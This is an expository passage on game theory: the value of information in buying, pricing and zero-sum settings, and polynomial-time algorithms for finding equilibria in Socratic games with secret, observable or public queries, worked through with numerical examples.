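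If learning has any cost, the good equilibrium no longer exists. A buyer who expects a price of 0.5 will not pay to find out whether her value is 0.8 or 0.9, because she would buy either way. The most she will pay for is a yes-or-no signal about whether to buy. The seller's best reply is to charge what she expects the good to be worth after one of the two answers. If he charges the lower amount, she always buys and did not need the signal. If he charges the higher amount, she gains nothing from buying and has wasted the money she spent on the signal. So the buyer learns something only if the seller randomizes his price, as in the 2-or-3 market.

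Ravid and colleagues prove that the seller randomizes his price over an interval. He will do this only if every price in the interval earns the same expected profit π, so the buyer must accept a price p with probability π/p. Doubling the price therefore halves the chance of a sale. This condition determines the form of the buyer's signal, which is the same at every positive cost of learning and in the limit as the cost goes to zero. When learning is free, only the worst equilibrium has a signal of this form.

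In their worked example, a signal costs κ times the variance of the buyer's resulting estimate. At κ = 1, the seller picks a price at random, with every price between about 0.23 and 0.73 equally likely. The buyer's payoff is about 0.07, exactly what she would get by learning nothing and buying whenever the price was below 0.5. Once κ falls below about 0.75, further reductions no longer change what she learns. They only make the seller more likely to charge the high price of about 0.71, so the buyer's payoff falls towards 0.04 as information gets cheaper.

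This depends on the buyer being free to buy vague answers. If she could learn only everything or nothing, the seller would charge 0.5 however often he thought she learned, because 0.5 is the best price against an informed buyer and also the most an uninformed one would pay. She would learn whenever it cost less than 0.125, and as the cost approached zero, the outcome would approach the best equilibrium. But in the 2-or-3 market, vague answers would make no difference in the limit, because to be sure of choosing correctly at any price between 2 and 3, the buyer would have to know whether her value was 2 or 3, and a seller facing a buyer who knows this prefers to charge 2.

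Ravid and colleagues conclude that having information can be much better than having cheap access to it. They suggest that this may be why experienced bond traders get better prices than novices, though experience could also help in other ways. Trade can also fail entirely, which is worse than a high price. This happens in the limit as learning becomes free, if the good costs the seller more to supply than it is worth to the buyer on average. The buyer then learns nothing and never buys, even when the good is worth far more to her than it costs to supply.

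The buyer does badly largely because she chooses her signal in secret. In an earlier model by two of the same economists, Roesler and Szentes, the seller sees which signal the buyer has chosen before he sets a price, but not what it told her. Her best signal in that model is the same one she chooses in the worst equilibrium of the secret game. Since every price in the interval earns the seller the same profit, he can choose the lowest, about 0.2. She then always buys and gains about 0.3 on average, compared with 0.04 when she chooses the same signal in secret. A price of 0.2 could not be part of an equilibrium in the secret game, because she would buy at that price without paying for a signal.

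### What others know about what you know

Economists had long pointed to games in which a player with more information earns less in equilibrium. Bertschinger, Wolpert and colleagues give the example of two rival manufacturers in *Value of information in noncooperative games* (2014). Suppose, using invented numbers, that production is free and the price is 12 minus the total output. If the firms choose their outputs at the same time, each produces 4 and earns 16. If the second firm sees the first firm's output before choosing its own, the first firm produces 6, the second can do no better than 3, and their profits are 18 and 9. Seeing the first firm's output therefore lowers the second firm's profit by 7. The second firm would like to promise to produce 4 whatever it sees, but once the first firm has produced 6, keeping that promise would earn it 8 instead of 9.

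Neyman (1991), in *The positive value of information*, objected to how such examples measure the value of information. They compare the equilibria of two separate games, one where the player is informed and one where the player is not, and the opponents know which game they are in. The comparison therefore changes both what the player knows and what everyone else knows about the player. Neyman argued that both situations should be parts of a single larger game, and proved that a player who alone becomes better informed in such a game cannot be worse off in equilibrium. For example, if a hidden coin toss decides whether a card player gets to peek at an extra card, the opponents cannot adjust to the peek, so the player can at least play as if it had never happened.

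Liu's *Common Knowledge, Ambiguity, and the Value of Information in Games* gives a numerical example that separates the effect of learning the state of the world from the effect of the opponent knowing about it. A player expects a payoff of 2 when neither side knows the state. If the player learns it and the opponent wrongly believes the player has not, the player expects 3. If the opponent knows that the player has learned it, the player expects only 1. Learning the state therefore raises the player's expected payoff by 1, and the opponent's awareness lowers it by 2.

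Neyman's reply explains the manufacturer's case, and also the farmers', since a farmer who heard the forecast alone could still sign the agreement or refuse it. It applies less well to the buyer in *Learning Before Trading*. Nobody sees her learn, but the seller knows that she could and how cheap learning has become, and he sets his prices accordingly. An opponent's awareness can also help the player who asks. In the 2-or-3 market, when the seller could see the query, his awareness was the only thing that made the answer worth buying.

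### When more information helps everyone

Information can help all the players, only the one who receives it, only the one who doesn't, or nobody. Bassan, Gossner and colleagues (1997) give examples of each in *'I Don't Want to Know !'*. Some of their examples are coordination games, where one might expect shared information to be useful.

In *Positive value of information in games* (2003), Bassan, Gossner and colleagues found a condition under which everyone gains from better information. The condition is that, of all the combinations of payoffs the players could reach with the better information, one is at least as good for every player as any other. That combination is an equilibrium, because no player can do better by deviating. No equilibrium with less information gives any player more, because knowing less doesn't make better payoffs possible. A decision by one person always meets the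 condition, because a single player's payoffs have a single maximum.

The condition also holds for two friends who want to meet at a café. Suppose one of two cafés is closed, each with probability 1/2, and each friend gets 1 if they meet at the open one and 0 otherwise. Without information, the best they can do is pick the same café and meet half the time. If both learn which is open, they can always meet. But the condition guarantees only that this outcome is an equilibrium. If each friend expects the other to go to the closed café, neither gains by going to the open one alone.

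Bassan and colleagues also show that the condition cannot be weakened in general. Whenever the possible payoffs involve some conflict over which outcome is best, there is a game with those payoffs in which some player prefers an equilibrium with less information, though information does not do harm in every such game. Bertschinger and colleagues similarly find that in nearly every game, some small change would give a player less information and a higher payoff, unless one restricts which features of the game may change.

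The better-informed of two players does not always do better, either. *On Fundamental versus Strategic Uncertainty* (Awaya and Krishna, 2020) gives an example in which two investors each decide whether to back a project. Backing it pays θ if both back it and θ − 1 if only one does, and staying out pays 0. The value of θ is −1, 0.8 or 2 with equal probability. One investor knows θ exactly. The other gets a report that is always bad when θ is −1, always good when it is 2, and equally likely to be either when it is 0.8. In equilibrium, the second investor follows the report, and the first backs the project unless θ is −1.

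Their payoffs differ only when θ is 0.8. The informed investor then backs the project without knowing whether the other will, and expects ½ × 0.8 − ½ × 0.2 = 0.3. The other investor never backs it alone and expects 0.4. The informed investor knows θ perfectly but cannot tell what a badly informed partner will do. Awaya and Krishna stress that they are comparing two players, so their result does not mean that the informed investor would gain by forgetting θ.

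### Why two-player zero-sum games are safer

In a two-player zero-sum game, extra information for one player alone never lowers that player's equilibrium payoff, even if the opponent knows about it. The informed player can ignore the information and play the old strategy, which still guarantees the game's original value V whatever the opponent has noticed. *What restrictions do Bayesian games impose on the value of information?* (Lehrer and Rosenberg, 2003) starts from this fact. The manufacturer had no such guarantee, because its profit of 16 depended on its rival producing 4, and the rival could stop doing so.

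An early pricing example in Ponssard's *The Value of Information in Strictly Competitive Situations* (1974) shows how much of the benefit remains when others can see the query. A leading firm sets a high or low price, and a follower sees it and then sets its own. The market is equally likely to be bad or good. In each kind of market, the firms' payoffs add up to a fixed total, so what one gains the other loses.

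| Leader's price, follower's price | Payoffs in a bad market | Payoffs in a good market |
|---|---|---|
| Low, low | 5, 1 | 5, 4 |
| Low, high | 1, 5 | 6, 3 |
| High, low | 3, 3 | 4, 5 |
| High, high | 2, 4 | 7, 2 |

If neither firm knows the market, the follower does the opposite of whatever the leader does, and the leader expects a payoff of 3.5. If the leader orders a market study and the follower never finds out, the follower keeps doing the opposite. The leader can then price high in a bad market and low in a good one, and expects (3 + 6)/2 = 4.5. If the study is published, the follower copies the leader, and the leader expects (2 + 5)/2 = 3.5, the same as with no study.

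Ponssard was interested in the case between these two, in which the follower knows about the study but not its result. If the leader always priced high in a bad market and low in a good one, the follower could infer the result from the price, and the leader would again expect only 3.5. So the leader randomizes, pricing low with probability 8/11 in a good market and 2/11 in a bad one. When the price is low, the market is then good only four times in five, which leaves the follower indifferent between copying and doing the opposite. The leader expects about 4.05. The follower's knowledge of the study removes almost half of the leader's gain from it, but cannot turn that gain into a loss.

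An answer that both players receive can leave a player worse off. In one of Lehrer and Rosenberg's examples, a player expects 1/3 if nobody knows which of two equally likely games they are playing, 1/2 if only that player knows, and 1/4 if both do. They prove that shared information can raise or lower a player's payoff by any amount, and that the effect can switch back and forth as the players learn more. When only one player learns, that player's payoff can never fall, but the gains need not follow any other pattern, so a first answer may be worth nothing and a second a great deal. Their *Information and Its Value in Zero-Sum Repeated Games* (2003) shows that these gains are just as unrestricted when the players meet repeatedly and can study each other's past moves.

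Bassan and colleagues add that the players must agree on the prior probabilities. Even a small disagreement can make a player in a zero-sum game refuse free information.

The protection also assumes that the opponent's information stays the same. That assumption failed in the campaign game, which is zero-sum apart from the survey costs. A cheaper survey could hurt Player I there because Player II responded by buying surveys more often. If only Player I could buy a survey, the option could do no harm at any price, because Player I could decline it, toss a coin and still expect to win 1/4.

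## Computing an equilibrium when queries are secret

Two short equations solved the campaign game because each side was in effect choosing whether to survey. But with five queries, ten signals and three actions, each player has 295,245 pure strategies, and it isn't clear in advance which of them an equilibrium will use. Lepinski and colleagues therefore looked for a polynomial-time algorithm, meaning one whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of the game's description. Such algorithms exist for two-player constant-sum games and use linear programming, which finds numbers that satisfy a list of linear equations and inequalities.

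These algorithms can't be applied directly to Socratic games, because query costs stop the whole game from being constant-sum even if every possible world is. The standard linear program also needs a variable or a constraint for every pure strategy, which is far too many to write down.

### Payoff sums that split in two

In the campaign game, the two sides' net payoffs add up to the following:

| Sum of net payoffs | Player II does not survey | Player II surveys |
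|---|---|---|
| Player I does not survey | 0 | −0.3 |
| Player I surveys | −0.1 | −0.4 |

Each sum is a number set by Player I's choice (0 or −0.1) plus a number set by Player II's choice (0 or −0.3). Lepinski and colleagues call these numbers labels, and call a two-player game strategically zero-sum if it has labels ℓ for which

u_I(a_I, a_II) + u_II(a_I, a_II) = ℓ(I, a_I) + ℓ(II, a_II)

for every pair of actions. Every constant-sum game qualifies.

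A strategically zero-sum game has the same equilibria as some zero-sum game. Suppose each campaign paid its survey fee to its rival instead of to a pollster. Each would receive extra income whenever its rival surveyed, but it could not control that, so the income would not affect its choices. No money would leave the game, so the game would be zero-sum. Player I's payoffs would be 0.25 and 0.3 in the first row of the table and 0.4 and 0.2 in the second, and the campaigns would still survey with probabilities 0.2 and 0.6. *Strategic Decompositions of Normal Form Games* (Hwang and Rey-Bellet, 2016) applies the same kind of transfer to contests in which rivals spend money to improve their chances of winning a prize.

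In a 2-by-2 game, the sums split in this way if the two diagonals of the table have the same total. Here they do, since 0 + (−0.4) = −0.3 + (−0.1). The game between two drivers at a crossing fails this test. The drivers' payoffs add up to 0 if both stop, −200 if both go and 1 if only one goes, so the diagonals total −200 and 2.

For larger games, Lepinski and colleagues' Theorem 3.1 turns the test into a statement about the rank of a matrix. They form a matrix M by raising 2 to the power of each payoff sum. If the sums split, then

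M_ij = 2^ℓ(I, i) · 2^ℓ(II, j)

so every row is a multiple of every other row, which is what it means for a matrix of positive numbers to have rank 1. In the campaign game the rows are (1, 0.812) and (0.933, 0.758), and the second is 0.933 times the first. The reverse also holds: if M has rank 1, each entry is a row factor times a column factor, and the logarithms of these factors are the labels.

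Heyman and Gupta (2019), in *On the Computation of Strategically Equivalent Rank-0 Games*, use a check that needs no powers. It takes one row and one column of the table of sums, computes what the other entries would be if the sums split, and compares them with the actual entries. Heyman and Gupta use "rank of a game" differently, to mean the rank of the table of sums itself. The campaign game has rank 2 in that sense, although its M has rank 1.

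### The wider class of 1978

Lepinski and colleagues took the name from Moulin and Vial's *Strategically zero-sum games* (1978). Moulin and Vial showed that strategically zero-sum games are exactly the games in which a correlated recommendation can never improve on an equilibrium where every player uses each action with positive probability. At the crossing, a traffic light raises each driver's expected payoff from 0 to 1/2, so that game is not strategically zero-sum.

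Moulin and Vial's class is wider than the one in the 2006 paper. As Heyman and Gupta (2019) explain in *Rank Reduction in Bimatrix Games*, Moulin and Vial treat two games as equivalent if one can turn the first into the second by multiplying each player's payoffs by a positive number, which can differ between players, and then adding amounts that depend only on the opponent's action. The 2006 definition allows the added amounts but not different multipliers.

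Doubling Player II's payoffs in Rock-Paper-Scissors, for example, changes nobody's incentives, so the game stays in the 1978 class. But the two players' payoffs then add up to 1 when Player I loses, −1 when Player I wins and 0 in a tie. If Player I chooses between rock and paper, and Player II between rock and scissors, the diagonals of these sums total 1 and −2, so the game fails the 2006 test.

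This difference matters when there are several worlds. If the same multiplier works in all of them, one can rescale Player II's payoffs and query costs before starting, and the 2006 algorithm still applies. If different worlds need different multipliers, it may not. Suppose two friends each get 1 if they meet and 0 otherwise. The same game can arise from two equally likely worlds:

| Payoffs if the friends meet | Player I | Player II |
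|---|---|---|
| First world | 6 | −6 |
| Second world | −4 | 8 |
| Average | 1 | 1 |

The first world is zero-sum, and halving Player II's payoffs makes the second zero-sum too, so both are in Moulin and Vial's class. But players who cannot tell the two worlds apart have no conflict.

We can split any two-player game this way. If A and B are the two players' payoff tables, let Player I get 4A + 2B in the first world and −2A − 2B in the second, while Player II gets −4A − 2B and 4A + 4B. Both worlds belong to the wider class, and the averages are A and B. An algorithm that efficiently solved every Socratic game with such worlds would therefore efficiently find equilibria in every two-player game, which computer scientists believe is impossible.

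### The variables and constraints

Lepinski and colleagues avoid listing pure strategies by describing behaviour with query and response probabilities. The chance of making a query and then taking an action is the product of two such probabilities, and a linear program cannot multiply its unknowns. They therefore make the product itself a variable. Their program has three kinds of variable for each player:

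- y_q is the probability that the player makes query q.
- x_{a,q,w} is the probability that the player makes query q and takes action a if the real world is w.
- ρ is the player's expected payoff.

In the equilibrium of the campaign game, Player I surveys with probability 0.2. If California is decisive, Player I's x is 0.2 for surveying and choosing California, 0 for surveying and choosing New York, and 0.4 for choosing each state without surveying.

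| Constraint | What it requires |
|---|---|
| I | No pure strategy gives Player I more than ρ_I against Player II's behaviour |
| II | No pure strategy gives Player II more than ρ_II against Player I's behaviour |
| III | In every world, each player's x values add up to 1 |
| IV | No x is negative |
| V | A player makes each query equally often in every world |
| VI | If a query returns the same signal in two worlds, the player acts the same way after it in both |
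| VII | ρ_I and ρ_II add up to the players' actual total payoff |

Constraints V and VI prevent players from using information they have not bought. Without constraint VI, a campaign with no survey could still advertise in California whenever California was decisive.

Constraint I is really a long list of inequalities, one for each pure strategy of Player I. Each is linear because it fixes what Player I does, which leaves only Player II's x values and ρ_I unknown. Constraint II works the same way. Constraint VII is a single equation:

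ρ_I + ρ_II = Σ p(w) · x_{a,q,w} · [ℓ(a, w) − δ(q)]

The sum covers both players, with each player's own x values, labels and query costs.

### Why the payoffs have to add up

Constraints I and II do not by themselves ensure an equilibrium, because they only set minimum values for ρ_I and ρ_II, and any behaviour satisfies them if these numbers are large enough. Constraint VII prevents ρ_I and ρ_II from being raised freely to satisfy them.

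Let v_I be what Player I actually expects from a given pair of strategies, and b_I the most Player I could expect by changing only their own strategy. Define v_II and b_II in the same way. By definition b_I ≥ v_I and b_II ≥ v_II, while constraints I and II require ρ_I ≥ b_I and ρ_II ≥ b_II. Together these give

ρ_I + ρ_II ≥ b_I + b_II ≥ v_I + v_II

Constraint VII makes the two ends equal, so everything in between must be equal too. Hence b_I = v_I and b_II = v_II. Neither player can gain by changing strategy, so the two strategies form a Nash equilibrium.

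In the campaign game, the labels are 0 because each world is zero-sum, so the right side of constraint VII is the negative of the expected spending on surveys, which is −0.2. The equilibrium payoffs, 0.1 and −0.3, also add up to −0.2.

Suppose that neither campaign surveys and both toss coins. Player I could get 0.4 by surveying, so constraint I requires ρ_I to be at least 0.4. Player II cannot improve on −0.25, so ρ_II must be at least −0.25. Their sum is then at least 0.15, but constraint VII requires it to be 0 because neither player is spending anything. The 0.15 difference is what Player I would gain by buying a survey.

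Constraint VII is linear only because the players' total payoff is the sum of one term that depends on Player I's action and another that depends on Player II's. In most games the total depends on the combination of both actions, so the constraint would contain products of Player I's unknowns and Player II's.

Secrecy is also necessary. If queries are secret, what Player I does after a signal depends only on Player I's own plan, so each plan has a label equal to the average label of its actions across the worlds, minus its query cost. The whole Socratic game is then strategically zero-sum if each of its worlds is. The statement in Lepinski and colleagues' introduction that such a game is not strategically zero-sum applies only to observable queries, where Player I's action can depend on what Player II asked.

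The program's solutions are exactly the equilibria, so there is nothing to maximise. Nash's theorem guarantees that a solution exists. There may be several, but Heyman and Gupta note that equilibrium strategies are interchangeable in a strategically zero-sum game. If each campaign computed a different equilibrium and played its own part of it, the result would still be an equilibrium. This was not guaranteed for the two friends choosing between cafés. A player's payoff can still differ between equilibria, since part of it may depend only on what the opponent does.

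### Testing one plan instead of 295,245

With 100 worlds, five queries and three actions, the program has 3,012 variables, which is manageable. But if each query can return ten signals, constraints I and II each contain 295,245 inequalities. Lepinski and colleagues therefore use the ellipsoid method, which does not require a full list of the inequalities.

The method starts with an ellipsoid, the many-dimensional version of an oval, that is large enough to contain a solution if there is one. It tests the centre. If the centre violates a constraint, all the solutions lie on one side of a cut through it, so the method draws a smaller ellipsoid around that half and repeats the test. The number of rounds depends on the number of variables and the length of the numbers in the problem, but not on the number of constraints. The equations make the set of solutions infinitely thin in some directions,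 so the ellipsoids could shrink around it forever. The standard remedy, outlined in the Princeton lecture slides *Linear Programming III*, is to loosen the constraints slightly, so that the set of solutions is either empty or larger than a known minimum size.

Each round requires a separation oracle, a procedure that takes a proposed point and either confirms that it satisfies every constraint or finds one that it violates. Constraints III to VII are few enough to check one at a time. The oracle checks constraint I in three steps.

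It begins by finding Player I's best action after each signal. For a query q, a signal s and an action a, it computes

score(a, q, s) = Σ p(w) · x_{a_II,q_II,w} · u_I(a, a_II; w)

where the sum runs over the worlds in which q returns s and over everything Player II might do. The action with the highest score is the best response to that signal. The oracle can treat each signal separately because a player never receives two signals from one query. For ten signals and three actions, it compares 30 scores instead of 59,049 response functions.

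Next, it adds up the best scores for each query and subtracts the query's cost:

best payoff from q = Σₛ maxₐ score(a, q, s) − δ_I(q)

Apart from the cost, this is the first half of the formula for the value of a question, with the opponent's behaviour included. Player I's best pure strategy is the query with the highest total, together with its best responses.

Finally, the oracle tests the inequality for that strategy alone. If ρ_I is at least the best strategy's payoff, it is at least every other strategy's payoff too, so all 295,245 inequalities hold. If ρ_I is smaller, the oracle has found a violated constraint. It then does the same for Player II.

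In the campaign game, constraints III to VII hold at the point where both sides toss coins without surveying, with ρ_I = 0.25 and ρ_II = −0.25. Without a survey, each state has a score of 1/4, so Player I's best payoff is 0.25. With a survey, advertising in the state it indicates scores 1/4 after either signal, and advertising in the other state scores 0. Player I's best payoff with a survey is therefore 1/4 + 1/4 − 0.1 = 0.4. Since this is more than 0.25, the oracle returns the inequality for "survey, then advertise in the decisive state", and the method cuts away every point that violates it.

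The oracle runs in polynomial time, and the ellipsoid method calls it a polynomial number of times. This proves Lepinski and colleagues' Theorem 4.3, which states that a polynomial-time algorithm can find a Nash equilibrium in any two-player Socratic game with unobservable queries and strategically zero-sum worlds.

The ellipsoid method is useful for proofs but too slow for most practical work. *Linear Programming III* describes it as a theoretical result and advises students not to implement it. Fortunately, one can write the oracle's arithmetic into the linear program itself. For each query and signal, add a variable v_{q,s} that must be at least as large as the score of every action. Then replace constraint I with one inequality per query:

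ρ_I ≥ Σₛ v_{q,s} − δ_I(q)

In the large example, this replaces 295,245 inequalities with 155, and ordinary software can solve the resulting program. The linear program for two-player zero-sum games with sequential moves, described in *Dominated Actions in Imperfect-Information Games* (2025), is based on a similar idea.

Another option is fictitious play, in which each player repeatedly plays the best response to the opponent's average behaviour so far. The oracle already computes these responses, and Heyman and Gupta point out that the process converges in strategically zero-sum games, though this result gives no rate of convergence. When one side has too many strategies to list, *Polynomial-Time Computation of Exact Φ-Equilibria in Polyhedral Games* (2024) shows that an oracle can return a good enough response instead of the best one.

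All these methods assume that players remember their own queries and signals. Lepinski and colleagues built on an algorithm by Daphne Koller and Nimrod Megiddo (1992) that depends on the same assumption. Koller and Megiddo showed that if a player may forget earlier moves or information, determining whether that player can guarantee a given payoff is NP-hard, even in a zero-sum game.

### Where the method stops

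Players may want to make a second query after seeing the answer to the first. The 2006 method can handle this if the number of rounds is fixed and the queries stay secret. In the large example, a player can have 50 combinations of query and signal after one round, 2,500 after two and 125,000 after three. If the number of rounds grows with the size of the game, the number of combinations grows exponentially. Lepinski and colleagues leave that problem open.

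The method also does not extend to three players. Player I's expected payoff would depend on the product of Player II's and Player III's probabilities, so constraint I would no longer be linear. Requiring the payoffs to add up to zero would not help, because any two-player game can be turned into a three-player zero-sum game by adding a player who has no choices and whose payoff cancels out the other two.

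The method also fails for two players if the payoff sums in some world do not split. Ordinary games are a special case of Socratic games, so solving all Socratic games is at least as hard as solving all ordinary ones. Finding a Nash equilibrium in an ordinary two-player game is PPAD-complete. PPAD is a class of problems that always have a solution, which one can reach by following a path from a known starting point, but the path may be exponentially long. "Complete" means that a polynomial-time algorithm for this problem would give one for every problem in the class. Nobody has found such an algorithm or proved that none exists.

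General two-player Socratic games are no harder than this, despite their huge number of pure strategies. One can draw the game as a tree with a branch for each possible course of play. With 100 worlds, and five queries and three actions per player, the tree has 100 × 5² × 3² = 22,500 endings, far fewer than the number of pure strategies. *Computing Normal-Form Correlated Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games is in PPAD* (Cheval, Horn and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work showing that finding an exact Nash equilibrium in such a two-player tree is also in PPAD, provided the players remember what they have done and seen.

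Settling for an approximate equilibrium helps only partly. *A Simple Algorithm Breaking the 1/3 Barrier for Approximate Nash Equilibria* (Li and Li, 2026) gives a polynomial-time algorithm for games with payoffs between 0 and 1. It finds strategies from which neither player can gain more than about 0.31 by switching. That is nearly a third of the payoff range, and the algorithm needs the full payoff table, which would be exponentially large for a Socratic game.

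Rubinstein (2016), in *Settling the complexity of computing approximate two-player Nash equilibria*, proved that no polynomial-time algorithm can find approximate equilibria of all two-player games below some fixed margin, assuming that the hardest problems in PPAD take roughly exponential time. Under the same assumption, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players*, extended this result to every margin below 1 for games with enough players. Two 2026 preprints, one by OpenAI and one by Anthropic's Claude, report refutations of a similar but better-known assumption about the logic problem 3-SAT. But Deng, Li and colleagues point out that the reported 3-SAT algorithms save too little time to contradict the assumption about PPAD.

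## Computing an equilibrium when queries are seen

The linear program for secret queries doesn't work when players can see each other's queries. If Player I can react to Player II's query, the chance that Player I takes a given action depends on how often Player II makes each query, so the program's payoff equation would contain products of the two players' unknowns and would not be linear. Lepinski and colleagues therefore use backward induction: they solve the last stage of the game first, then use the results to solve the stage before it.

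### One small game for each pair of queries

Suppose both players have made their queries and seen what the other asked. Each now holds a private signal, so they are in a Bayesian game in which a player's type is the signal received. The prior determines how likely each pair of signals is. The payoff from a pair of actions is its average over the worlds that fit both signals:

u(a_I, a_II; s_I, s_II) = Σ P(w | s_I, s_II) · u(a_I, a_II; w)

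In the campaign game, if only Player I surveys, Player I has two types ("California" and "New York") and Player II has one (the blank). As before, Player I expects to win 1/2 in equilibrium.

Each pair of queries defines one Bayesian game, so the campaigns have four and two players with five queries each have 25. The players can solve these games before choosing their queries only because queries are visible. If queries were secret, Player II's best action could depend on how often Player I surveys, which is determined in the first stage.

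Subtracting the query costs from the expected payoffs of the Bayesian games gives the payoffs of a first-stage game in which the actions are queries. For the campaigns, these are the net payoffs in the table that led to the survey probabilities of 0.2 and 0.6. For example, Player I's net payoff of 0.4 for surveying alone is the 1/2 from the Bayesian game minus the survey's cost of 0.1. The campaigns choose their queries with those probabilities, then play the equilibrium of the Bayesian game they reach.

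Lepinski and colleagues state in Lemma 5.1 that combining the stages this way always produces a Nash equilibrium of the whole game. If Player I switches to a different query, Player II sees it and plays the equilibrium of the Bayesian game that follows, so Player I can get at most the payoff listed in the first-stage table. In the first-stage equilibrium no other query has a higher expected payoff, so Player I cannot gain by changing the query, the later actions or both.

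The lemma holds for any payoffs. The same reasoning solved the market in which the seller saw whether the buyer had learned the good's value. It first gave the seller's prices for an informed and an uninformed buyer, and then the buyer's decision whether to learn.

### Worlds with a constant sum

This becomes a fast algorithm only if both the Bayesian games and the first-stage game can be solved quickly. Theorem 5.3 handles the Bayesian games by treating each one as a Socratic game in which each player's only query reveals their own type. Since neither player has a choice of query, seeing which query the other makes reveals nothing, and the algorithm for secret queries applies if the worlds are strategically zero-sum.

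Lemma 5.2 deals with the first stage. If the payoffs in each world w always add up to a constant c_w, the players' expected total before query costs is Σ p(w) · c_w, whatever they query and play. So each pair of payoffs in the first-stage table adds up to this number, minus one cost that depends only on Player I's query and another that depends only on Player II's. That makes the first-stage game strategically zero-sum, and the same algorithm can solve it. A polynomial-time algorithm can therefore find a Nash equilibrium in any two-player Socratic game with observable queries and constant-sum worlds (Theorem 5.4).

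The whole game could also be solved in one step. If the players paid their query costs to each other, as with the survey fees earlier, the game would become zero-sum without changing their incentives. It could then be solved with the linear program that Koller, Megiddo and Bernhard von Stengel published in 1996 for zero-sum game trees. However, a Nash equilibrium of the whole game may include a foolish response to a query that the rival never makes, while the two-stage method gives strategies that are sensible after every pair of queries.

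The direct method fails if players can make a second observable query after seeing the results of the first round. Player II's second query could then depend on Player I's first, so Player I could influence how much Player II pays. Lepinski and colleagues leave open how to compute equilibria with several rounds of observable queries.

### When the total depends on what players do

In a strategically zero-sum world, the players' total payoff can vary with their actions. Theorem 5.3 still solves the Bayesian games, but the first-stage game may no longer be strategically zero-sum.

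To see why, suppose that advertising costs Player I 0.3 and that Player I can also stay out of both states. The payoffs in each world then add up to −0.3 if Player I advertises and 0 if not, so both worlds are strategically zero-sum. By advertising, Player I expects to win 1/2 if it alone has surveyed, 1/4 if nobody has, and 0 if Player II has. Only the 1/2 is worth paying 0.3 for. Before survey costs, the total payoffs are therefore:

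| Total payoff before survey costs | Player II does not survey | Player II surveys |
|---|---|---|
| Player I does not survey | 0 | 0 |
| Player I surveys | −0.3 | 0 |

The diagonals have different sums, 0 and −0.3, so the totals cannot be written as one number for player I's query plus one for player II's. Player I's spending on advertising depends on both campaigns' queries.

A table this small is easy to solve, but a game with many queries has a large first-stage table, and nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for finding Nash equilibria in such tables in general. Lepinski and colleagues suspect, but do not prove, that Socratic games are harder to solve when queries are seen than when they are secret.

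They settle for a correlated equilibrium, in which a mediator recommends a query and a plan of responses to each player. A linear program can find the recommended queries, because its unknowns are the probabilities of pairs of queries and no two unknowns are multiplied together. A 5-by-5 table has 25 of these probabilities. They must satisfy 40 incentive conditions, which ensure that neither player gains by switching from any of the five queries that might be recommended to any of the four others.

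The mediator draws each player's recommended action independently from the Nash equilibria of the Bayesian games. Lemma 5.5 shows that the players will obey, even though they hear the recommendations before they query. In a Nash equilibrium, all the actions a player mixes over have the same expected payoff, and one player's draw contains no information about the other's. Hearing the draw early therefore gives neither player a reason to change their query.

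The mediator may be choosing among exponentially many combinations of plans, but the algorithm in Theorem 5.6 can draw a recommendation at random or compute the probability of any particular one without listing them all. The same approach works for worlds with any payoffs if the Bayesian games are easy to solve for some other reason, such as being very small.

### Public queries

With public queries, no player has private information when the second stage begins. The players may still not know which world is real, but they can average the payoffs over the remaining worlds and play an ordinary game. Lepinski and colleagues get the same results as for observable queries, with a simpler proof that does not use Bayesian games.

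In the original campaign game, a single public survey informs both sides, and Player II then avoids the decisive state. The first-stage table becomes:

| | Player II does not survey | Player II surveys |
|---|---|---|
| Player I does not survey | 0.25, −0.25 | 0, −0.3 |
| Player I surveys | −0.1, 0 | −0.1, −0.3 |

Player I never surveys, because doing so would only help Player II. Player II does not survey either, because a survey would cost 0.3 and prevent a loss of only 0.25. Both campaigns do better than when the answers were private and their payoffs were 0.1 and −0.3. But if Player II's survey cost less than 0.25, Player II would buy it and Player I would win nothing.

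### A recommendation that gives too much away

Lepinski and colleagues left open whether an efficient algorithm can find correlated equilibria in Socratic games with arbitrary payoffs. Finding such an algorithm seemed realistic, since a linear program finds correlated equilibria in any ordinary game whose payoff table is small enough to write down.

A correlated equilibrium is hard to use at both stages because players learn something useful from the actions recommended to them. A player who is told to take a disappointing action after one query may switch to another query that leads to a better recommendation.

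Anagnostides, Daskalakis and colleagues (2026), in *Normal-Form Correlation in Markov Games*, give an example of the same problem in a game without queries. Player 1 can stop and receive 5/4, or continue to a second stage in which Players 1 and 2 each choose between a Bach concert and a Stravinsky concert. If both choose Bach, Player 1 gets 2 and Player 2 gets 1. These payoffs are reversed if both choose Stravinsky, and both players get nothing if they choose differently. If a mediator tosses a coin and recommends the same concert to both, following the recommendation is a correlated equilibrium of the second stage, worth 3/2 on average to Player 1. Player 1 therefore continues under backward induction. But if Player 1 already knows that the recommendation will be Stravinsky, continuing is worth only 1, so stopping is better.

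Anagnostides and colleagues solve this with a constant-expectation correlated equilibrium, in which a player who obeys expects the same payoff whichever recommendation they receive. Nash equilibria have this property, which is why the construction in Lemma 5.5 works. For a fixed number of players, one can find an approximate equilibrium of this kind by trying a grid of possible payoffs and solving a linear program for each.

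Their algorithm finds approximate correlated equilibria in Markov games with a limited number of stages. A Markov game moves between states that every player can see, and the players' actions determine the probabilities of the next state. A Socratic game with public queries is a Markov game, because the queries and their answers form a state that everyone sees. The algorithm therefore resolves the 2006 question for public queries, up to a small error, and its running time grows only polynomially as the permitted error shrinks. It does not work if players have private signals.

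### Sealed recommendations

The mediator can also avoid the problem by revealing less in advance. In *Extensive-form correlated equilibrium* (2008), von Stengel and Forges proposed that the mediator draw a move for every situation a player could face, but tell the player each move only when its situation arises.

In the concert example, Player 1 would first hear only "continue". Continuing is worth 3/2 on average, so Player 1 obeys, and learns which concert to choose only after it is too late to stop. The coin toss is therefore part of an extensive-form correlated equilibrium, but not of a normal-form one, in which players receive their entire plan at the start. Lepinski and colleagues asked about the normal-form version, which is harder to satisfy because players know more when they consider disobeying.

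*Computing an Extensive-Form Correlated Equilibrium in Polynomial Time* (Huang and von Stengel, 2008) gives an efficient algorithm for the version with sealed envelopes. It applies to Socratic games with any payoffs, whether queries are secret, observable or public, because the game trees are not much larger than the games' descriptions. The algorithm therefore efficiently finds an equilibrium for players who accept a mediator at each step, even in games where nobody can efficiently find a Nash equilibrium.

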